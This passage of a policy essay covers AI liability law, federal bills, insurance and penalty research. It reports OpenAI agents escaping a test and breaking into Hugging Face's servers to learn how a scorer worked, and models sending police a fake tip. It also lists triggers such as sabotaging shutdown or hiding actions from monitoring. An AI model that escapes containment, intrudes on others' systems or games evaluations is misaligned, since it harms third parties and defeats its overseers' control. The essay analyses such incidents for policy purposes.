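No comparable federal law is in force, but members of Congress have introduced several bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

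Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Another is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An order would have to be proportionate, so the department might first require a developer to limit access or disable one capability.

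The bill might not have applied to the July attack. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill also excludes unreleased research models, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

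Labs should be able to provoke dangerous behavior in a sandbox without setting off a national emergency, so exempting tests has a purpose. But as written, the exemption also covers much of the work in which labs have recently lost control of their agents. A narrower exemption could cover only behavior that stays inside the sandbox.

Violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the higher fine might be too low to ensure compliance. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if an order shut down all its products, defying it could be cheaper than obeying. But an order limited to one capability would cost the company much less to follow, and a lab that openly defied the government would also risk further legal action and the loss of customers.

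Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the bill for other reasons. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power in time to stop a cyber intrusion. The July attack partly supports him, because nobody at OpenAI knew whose servers its agents had broken into until after the main intrusion was over. A kill switch is more useful against a danger that continues after someone has noticed it.

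The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would do more to change labs' internal practices. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the framework, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If those requirements were specific enough, a lab could no longer avoid a duty by promising less in its framework.

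The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor with access to unredacted records at any time. Unlike an Illinois auditor, who only has to check whether a lab kept its promises, the assessor would also judge whether the lab had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Because the lab would choose its assessor, the bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether assessors remain independent of the industry.

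The summary also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so a lab would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. If the minimum requirements included something like the invented lab's $50 million containment upgrade, the maximum fine for going without it would exceed the cost of the upgrade after 50 days. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. Willful defiance would also be a crime, so executives could not treat it purely as a business decision.

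The two bills conflict in one respect. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would give similar power to Homeland Security. If Congress wants both, it will have to decide which department is in charge.

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing and a December House vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the House has not passed it. The law firm also describes stricter proposals, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a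 new safety agency.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

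Supporters want companies to follow one set of rules, and a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters as preferring uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork." This argument is stronger for AI regulation in general than for frontier safety laws. Only three states have such laws, which apply to a handful of very large companies, and Illinois modeled its law on the other two. A lab could satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, so their laws are already close to a national standard.

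Opponents worry that Congress will replace state laws with weak rules and then fail to update them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said states had protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). He was responding to a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that led to the FRONTIER Act. That draft would have let states regulate how people use AI but blocked them for three years from regulating how companies build it (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The July attack happened during development, the stage that states would have been barred from regulating.

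On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the bill to set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. She has published a summary of this version but not the full text. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal law, and he is drafting his own bill.

In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. He signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

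Preemption would not end the lawsuits against OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws, which should include negligence, public nuisance and consumer protection. OpenAI might argue that a court order dictating how it tests its models amounts to a new state safety rule, but a judge could answer that California was enforcing the same laws it applies to every other business. If Congress passed the original version of the act, California would lose most of SB 53 and rely more on lawsuits like the one it filed in November.

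### The administration's case for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, think lawsuits should be the main way to enforce AI safety. Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," Stanciuc reports.

One argument for relying on lawsuits comes from Thierer's criticism of the Kill Switch Act. He fears that regulation creates a "false baseline of safety," where companies meet the government's requirements and stop, instead of competing to be safer. Strict liability would avoid this problem, but labs are now mainly subject to negligence, which also lets a company stop once it has met the required standard.

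Bessent's statement has a similar problem. Making creators liable for whatever they build would require strict liability, which the administration has not proposed. The administration relies on existing law, which Weil warns could leave no one liable for what an agent does. It could meet this objection by supporting a liability bill such as Trahan's CLAIM Act.

The White House has also found that it needs prompt notice of incidents, which lawsuits don't provide. On October 9, its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate late notification. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent the police a fake tip during testing. Anthropic would probably not have to report that incident under SB 53 unless someone was hurt or the models had deceived the company to avoid its controls.

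The demand makes sense even for someone who prefers lawsuits to regulation, because victims cannot sue if they don't know whose agents harmed them. But the demand appears to carry no fine, so a lab that fears being sued may still say as little as possible. A reporting law with a serious penalty would give the lab a reason to disclose what happened, and Congress could pass one without telling labs how to run their tests. SB 53's reports help victims less than they might, because the state keeps them confidential.

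OpenAI itself has asked for more than liability, calling in September 2026 for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that the company's leaders have compared making AI safe with making cars safe, in part by enforcing seat belt and traffic laws. Those laws apply even to drivers who have never had an accident.

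OpenAI also has business reasons to want such rules. If every lab has to monitor its tests, OpenAI can do so without falling behind a less careful rival, and a national law might spare it stricter state laws. OpenAI had already announced that it was spending much more on monitoring when it asked California to require monitoring, so the requirement might cost its competitors more than it cost OpenAI. As Engadget describes the request, it did not include higher fines.

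## Harms too large for a company to pay

The fines in state AI laws are too small to worry a frontier lab, but damages for the worst accidents could exceed everything the lab owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* showed how being judgment-proof weakens a company's reasons to be careful.

### A tenth of the harm

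A lab worth $1 trillion might run agents with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm, perhaps by disabling power grids and payment systems in several countries. The expected harm would be $1 billion a year. But the lab cannot lose more than it is worth, so it would weigh the risk at no more than $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose a better monitoring system would halve this risk for $80 million a year. It would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the lab only $50 million, so the lab would decline it. Negligence again gives the lab a stronger incentive, because a lab that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the monitoring as part of reasonable care, the system would save the lab the full $100 million it expects to pay in damages, so the lab would buy it. At $120 million, the lab would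 decline the system under either rule, even though it would prevent expected harm worth more than four times its cost.

The lab also has little financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller. An emergency plan that limited the damage to $2 trillion would save the lab no money, because the lab would go bankrupt either way.

A lab probably couldn't pay even a tenth of a $10 trillion harm, because much of its market value consists of profits that investors expect later, and a catastrophe could wipe those out before any victim collected. Investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion when it lists its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing, reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, which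 together would cover 1.3% of the harm. Anthropic has also committed to paying about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. In a bankruptcy, victims would have to share what was left with those suppliers.

If an AI system killed most of humanity, there might be no court left to award damages, and even the richest lab would pay none. The lab's executives would presumably die too, which gives them a reason for caution apart from the law, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss.

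### Character.AI's unpaid settlements

Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, is a small example of a defendant that may not be able to pay. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to a court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million and liabilities in the same range (Mint, *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*).

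Character.AI had reached preliminary settlements with five families who say its chatbots harmed their children, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that the settlements were neither final nor paid when the company filed for bankruptcy.

On December 2, Character.AI announced that it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and license technology to Disney for $20 million. A judge still had to approve both deals, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, so the families could not pursue the buyers for past harm. They would have to seek payment through the bankruptcy, where other creditors also want money, or from other defendants such as Google, which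 joined the settlements. Kentucky has tried another way around the problem by also naming the company's two founders as defendants in the Attorney General's *Complaint*.

Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and will reportedly pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the license (Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, also citing Reuters). Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, whom creditors cannot seize.

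Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal costs, but also said its business was unsustainable without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and that its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. A company losing $8 million to $9 million a month has little to lose from one more lawsuit. The threat of damages is probably weakest for companies that are also short of money for safety.

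### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. If so, ordinary damages would not make a lab account for most of the risk it creates, even under strict liability. He proposes that courts charge companies for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the company can still pay.

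Suppose the trillion-dollar lab also has a 5% chance each year of an escape that does $200 million of harm, and that both this accident and the $10 trillion disaster would result from the same weak containment. When the smaller accident happens, a court could calculate the punitive award as

D = P × (H − W) / p

where P is the yearly chance of the disaster, H is its harm, W is what the lab could pay after it, and p is the yearly chance of the smaller accident. The harm the lab would never pay for is $9 trillion, and one ten-thousandth of that is $900 million a year. Dividing by 5% gives $18 billion, which the lab would owe on top of the victim's $200 million. The lab can expect an accident like this about once in 20 years, and $18 billion is 20 years' worth of the $900 million. If no court would survive the disaster, W is zero and the award rises to $20 billion.

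If the monitoring system halves both risks, it now saves the lab about $505 million a year in expected payments, at a cost of $80 million. Unlike the enforcement multiplier, Weil's award makes the lab pay for harm that has not happened.

A lab could respond by preventing only the small accidents. If it cut the chance of one from 5% to 1% without making the disaster less likely, its expected punitive damages would fall from $900 million to $180 million a year. A court that knew about the change could raise the award to $90 billion, but if the lab kept cutting the chance and courts kept raising the award to match, the award itself would soon be too large to pay.

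Weil accepts that his scheme could give companies strong incentives to eliminate these "warning shots" without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also tend to reduce the risk of the uninsurable one.

### Could a court make such an award?

Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, that most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that his proposals are politically realistic. But the proposal also has serious legal problems. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy the Constitution.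 The award against the invented lab is 90 times the victim's loss. At a ratio of nine to one, a court could award only $1.8 billion, which would charge the lab for a tenth of the risk it now ignores.

One precedent helps Weil's side. In 1993, the Court let stand a $10 million punitive award in a case with $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007, in a smoker's widow's suit against Philip Morris, the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff, whereas almost all the harm from a $10 trillion disaster would fall on other people.

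Legislators could avoid these precedents by making the charge a civil penalty that the lab pays to the state. The penalty would have to comply with the constitutional ban on excessive fines, for which the Court has set no fixed ratio.

Courts would also need to know the chance of the disaster. A change in that one number changes the invented lab's award enormously:

| Yearly chance of the $10 trillion disaster | Punitive award | Multiple of the victim's loss |
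|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $180 billion | 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $18 billion | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.8 billion | 9 |

No AI system has caused such a disaster, so experts cannot estimate its frequency from past cases. A plaintiff's lawyer would surely quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25% (Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He was talking about AI in general, so an expert would still have to guess how much of that risk came from one lab's tests. But leaving the risk out, as courts do now, treats it as zero, which is almost certainly too low.

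Juries usually set punitive damages in the United States, and they may be poor at this kind of calculation. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade found in the 1990s that mock jurors largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was but differed widely on the dollar amount. In a 2000 study, W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed costs against risks before accepting a danger. A lab that estimated its chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore pay more than one that made no estimate. A statute could leave the calculation to a judge, as California does with civil penalties.

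### Would the Hugging Face attack qualify?

Whether the July attack qualifies under Weil's test depends on which precaution would have prevented it most cheaply. Fixing OpenAI's package service would have done little to prevent a larger disaster, but it might not have stopped this attack either, since the agents still got out after one route through the service was closed. Better monitoring or changes to the agents' training seem more likely to have worked. Both would also reduce the chance that a more capable agent escapes and does far more damage, so the attack probably qualifies.

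OpenAI could reply that its agents had a narrow aim, to find out how a scorer worked, so their break-ins are weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. A court might reduce the award for that reason. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the break-ins are unrelated to that risk, because agents that break into other companies over a test score might do so for other goals too.

Current law makes such an award very unlikely. California allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and for a company the evidence must implicate an officer, director or managing agent. OpenAI's claim that its leaders did not know about the message board would be a strong defense. A plaintiff must also win compensation to get punitive damages, and neither LASST nor the state is asking for damages. Even if Hugging Face sued and proved a loss of $5 million,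 a nine-to-one limit would cap the punitive award at $45 million, less than the hypothetical lab's containment upgrade costs.

### What insurers can do

Weil wants to make liability insurance compulsory, with the required amount increasing with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). This would help victims when a lab cannot pay. It could also change what the lab does before an accident, because an insurer with billions of dollars at stake has good reason to inspect. American boiler insurers have sent engineers to check their customers' boilers since the nineteenth century. A lab's insurer could similarly demand access to test logs, require staff to stop a test when an agent escapes, and charge less if the lab buys a containment upgrade.

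Shavell's 1986 article showed that this depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without the $50 million upgrade and pays for every accident, the lab saves nothing by buying the upgrade. Compulsory insurance would then make the lab less careful than it would be with its own money at risk.

Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the hacking insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security, so they learned to price the risk without making companies reduce it. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's, to give insurers better information.

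Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard insurance policies in the United States, has offered insurers wording that excludes harm from generative AI. An insurer that uses such an exclusion does not have to judge a lab's safety, and the exclusion gives the lab no reason to change any particular test.

EconoFact, citing the Financial Times, reports that in 2025 OpenAI could not buy enough insurance to cover its potential litigation costs. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits instead. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers. Insurers cannot afford to pay for one mistake that causes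 losses for many customers at once, as a flaw in a widely used model could.

AI also changes faster than insurers normally work. Tracey-Lee Kus, another Aon executive, said in April 2026 that cyber insurance is priced on past claims and that policies run for 12 months (quoted in Insurance Times). A lab can release several new models in that time, and past claims are little help in predicting what the next model might do.

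If the law required more insurance than anyone would sell, it would effectively ban the activity. Some supporters of a pause might welcome that, but insurers would make that decision without having to consider what the public gains from AI. Requiring only the cover that insurers now offer would leave the largest harms uninsured.

A lab that sets aside its own money for legal claims has an incentive to avoid them, but that incentive is limited because the lab can't lose more than it has. Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of copying their books. According to Mint, those authors had sought damages that could have reached trillions of dollars. One lawyer put the settlement at less than 1% of the company's valuation.

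### What Anthropic tells investors

In the October 2026 public filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the insurance industry "in the aggregate" might not be able to either.

The company also told investors that customers and users may bring claims over agents that go rogue, and that the law on such claims is uncertain, including whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. It warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate," as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports. Even enforceable caps would not normally bind a company like Hugging Face that had never agreed to them.

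Anthropic faces some of this risk even if its own agents behave well. In a filing, it wrote that a serious incident at any frontier lab could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in how its rivals test their models.

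Risk warnings are weak evidence of what a company expects. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, so lawyers tend to list everything they can think of. Anthropic's list is unusually long, at 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. The warnings could also help plaintiffs. Anthropic told investors that its models could gain access to third-party systems against a user's intentions, so it would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen such a break-in.

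### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover a plant for at most $60 million, far less than a serious accident could cost, and manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available insurance, committed up to $500 million of government money per accident, and capped total liability at $560 million.

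Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. Each large plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out. After a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

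After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the system's insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The system's effect on safety is harder to establish. Insurers send their own engineers into plants, and because owners share the payments, each can lose money from another's mistake. Months after Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect and grade each plant. But an owner's maximum contribution was then only $5 million per reactor, so the utilities were probably motivated more by fear that another accident would shut down the whole industry. Federal regulators also license and inspect every plant, so it is difficult to credit the insurance system with much of the improvement in safety.

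The liability cap is a subsidy, since operators do not pay to insure against harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Japan had no cap when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, but the operator could not pay all the compensation, which has reached several times the American limit. The Japanese government provided financing and took control of the company.

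A cap like the nuclear one would make little sense for the largest AI labs. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026 were about eight times the nuclear fund, so a $16 billion cap would excuse the company from paying for harm it could afford to cover. The labs also don't need protection from liability to attract investors, unlike reactor builders in 1957.

Shared payments seem more worth copying. If an accident at OpenAI cost Anthropic, Google and Meta several billion dollars each, they would have a strong reason to insist that OpenAI test its agents safely. Labs are unlikely to let rivals examine their unreleased models, so they would probably need an independent inspector, as the nuclear utilities did.

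## What penalties have done to safety inside firms in other industries

When chance or an arbitrary rule decides which firms face a penalty, the effect of penalties on safety is easier to measure than it was in nuclear power. Researchers have found such cases in several industries. None of their studies involves an AI developer, so their findings apply to a frontier lab only as far as it resembles a factory, a paper mill or a hospital.

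### Inspections and press releases

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the workplaces it inspects at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2019), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found a 9% fall in serious injuries over five years in a federal program that also assigned some inspections at random.

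These studies measure the effect of the whole inspection, so they can't separate the effect of a fine from that of an inspector pointing out an unguarded machine. They are better evidence for inspecting labs than for fining them. Factory inspectors also work from detailed rules about guardrails and wiring, and nobody has written equivalent rules for sandboxes containing hacking agents.

The 2012 study found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, which is some reassurance for people who worry that legal pressure will make American labs lose their lead. But a factory can keep working when it adds a guardrail, while halting a lab's tests for a month could set the lab back far more.

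Penalties can also affect firms that nobody has inspected. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not announce the rule publicly. An employer that owes $41,000 is probably much like one that owes $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared employers on either side of the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity.

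*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at others in the same industry within five kilometers. Serious injuries fell too. The paper calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

The estimate of 210 is less certain than the finding that publicity helped. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. The regional offices also followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points.

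Johnson argues that employers improved because workers can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. After a press release, nearby employers improved a lot where unions were strong, but in the original study he found no improvement where unions were weak.

Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they are scarce and can easily find another job, which gives them similar power. But factory workers use their power to protect themselves, while a lab's staff would have to use theirs to protect outsiders like Hugging Face.

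Some employers also learned something new from the publicity, since OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year and many managers may never have thought about a fine. The labs' lawyers are unlikely to need a press release to learn that California has sued OpenAI. Another news story about an escaped agent would therefore probably have less effect than one would expect from Johnson's figures, unless it revealed something the industry did not know.

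### How one paper mill's fine affected the others

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills broke their pollution limits 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000, which is very little for a large mill.

A single additional fine on one mill reduced violations at mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that weren't fined improved almost as much as the one that was. Shimshack and Ward argue that managers are unsure how tough their regulator is and learn from what happens to other mills. By the second year, the reduction had shrunk to about 27%.

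Whether there was a fine mattered much more than its size. When fines were 1% larger, violations were only about 0.11% lower. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect. This is discouraging for the FTC, whose first order against a company often involves no money.

Frontier labs are in a similar position to mills in the same state, because most have their headquarters in California, face the same attorney general and can read the same court filings. If California wins a penalty from OpenAI, lawyers at Anthropic, Google and Meta will revise their estimates of what an escape could cost them.

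But the mills' regulators had information that the labs' regulators lack. Each mill had to measure its discharges and report them monthly, and employees who falsified a report could go to jail. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more pollution in months when an inspector visited, as they would have if they were cheating in other months.

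No comparable monthly number exists for AI containment. If a fine makes a lab report fewer escapes, outsiders will not know whether fewer agents escaped or staff became less willing to call something an escape.

The mills also knew how to comply. Accidental violations were rare, because pollution depended on maintenance, output and other things managers controlled. A fine can push a lab to install monitoring it already knows how to build, but is less likely to produce a containment method that nobody has invented, at least within a year.

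### Hospitals and malpractice suits

Medicine is the best-studied test of whether private lawsuits improve safety. The results point in different directions.

Active-duty US military personnel could not sue over care at military hospitals, but their families could, and so could anyone the military health system sent to a civilian hospital. When some base hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The evidence, which they call suggestive, implies that fear of being sued leads doctors to order extra care that does little good.

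Zabinski and Black (2022) found in *The deterrent effect of tort law* that after five states capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses, hospitals in those states had higher rates of preventable injuries than hospitals elsewhere. Relias Media reports that deaths did not rise. The states were Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new research.

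Both studies can be right. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order another scan, which looks careful in court but may not help the patient, while a hospital with the same fear can change how it prevents infections or checks for objects left inside patients after surgery. Zabinski and Black measured failures like these infections and leftover objects. A frontier lab is more like the hospital, because it controls the whole system in which its staff work. But it could still respond like the doctor, by producing more documents and sign-offs that would impress a jury without helping the lab catch an escaping AI agent any sooner.

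Insurance also shields doctors from the cost of their mistakes. Malpractice insurers pay most awards and often charge a careless doctor about the same premium as a careful colleague in the same specialty. A lab that cannot buy enough insurance might react more strongly to liability than doctors do.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) offers another reason why the effects in medicine are modest. Courts mostly judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows common practice is already fairly safe from liability, and changing the size of the damages gives that doctor little reason to do better. Frakes and Jena found signs that doctors respond more when the law changes the standard of care itself.

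If courts in negligence suits judge labs only against what labs already do, higher damages may achieve little. A ruling that labs must, for example, stop every test after an agent reaches the internet could change labs' practices more than a large award with no explanation of what the lab should have done.

Evidence from car accidents does not settle whether the threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful. Some states restrict lawsuits between drivers and have each driver's own insurer pay instead, which should lead to less careful driving if the threat matters. Nearly a dozen attempts to measure this effect have produced mixed results, according to Jotwell. Drivers also have a strong reason to avoid crashes regardless of the law, since they might be hurt themselves. A lab that puts outsiders at risk has less of this reason to be careful.

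### When a fine works like a price

In early 1998, researchers began recording how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of 10 minutes or more. Gneezy and Rustichini, who reported the study in *A Fine is a Price* (2000), expected lateness to fall, as standard theory predicts.

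Late pickups at the six centers rose from an average of 8 a week per center before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. In the four weeks after the centers dropped the fine, the average was almost 19. There was no similar increase at the four centers that never had a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations. The first is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt that they were buying extra child care, at about half a babysitter's hourly rate. The second is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract had not mentioned a penalty for lateness, so a parent could worry that the center might eventually expel the child. Once the center announced a small fine, parents concluded that nothing worse would happen, which also explains why they kept arriving late after the center dropped the fine.

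Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town with 32 after-school centers, got the opposite result when it began fining late parents in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. It had also consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these features mattered or whether lateness would have fallen somewhat anyway.

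The explanation about information seems to fit companies best. A lab cannot know what a court will do after a serious escape, and some possibilities, such as an order to halt testing, are alarming. Suppose California's case ends with OpenAI paying $400,000 for 80 incidents and changing nothing else. Other labs would learn that losing control of an agent costs about $5,000, and they might then take less care than they did when the penalty was uncertain.

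The small fines on paper mills did not have this effect. A mill that paid $48,000 still faced the same regulator, which could impose larger fines (the largest in the study was $600,000) and was likely to punish a second violation more severely. Other mills seem to have taken the fine as a sign that more might follow, whereas the Haifa parents took theirs as the limit. A first penalty against a lab therefore needs a credible threat of something worse, such as a bigger fine or a court order, just as the French town could exclude a child.

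The day-care result is popular, but its limits are often overlooked. The fine was tiny, the staff caught every late parent, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to work. It is also unclear whether a company can feel guilt as a parent does, though its engineers can. A lab could become less careful if staff who used to ask whether a test was safe start asking whether the lawyers have approved it.

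### Facebook under an FTC order

Facebook, now Meta, is a closer comparison for an AI lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars than day-care parents or paper mills are. The FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. The settlement, which became final in 2012, carried no fine but required Facebook to run a privacy program and hire an outside assessor to review it every two years for 20 years.

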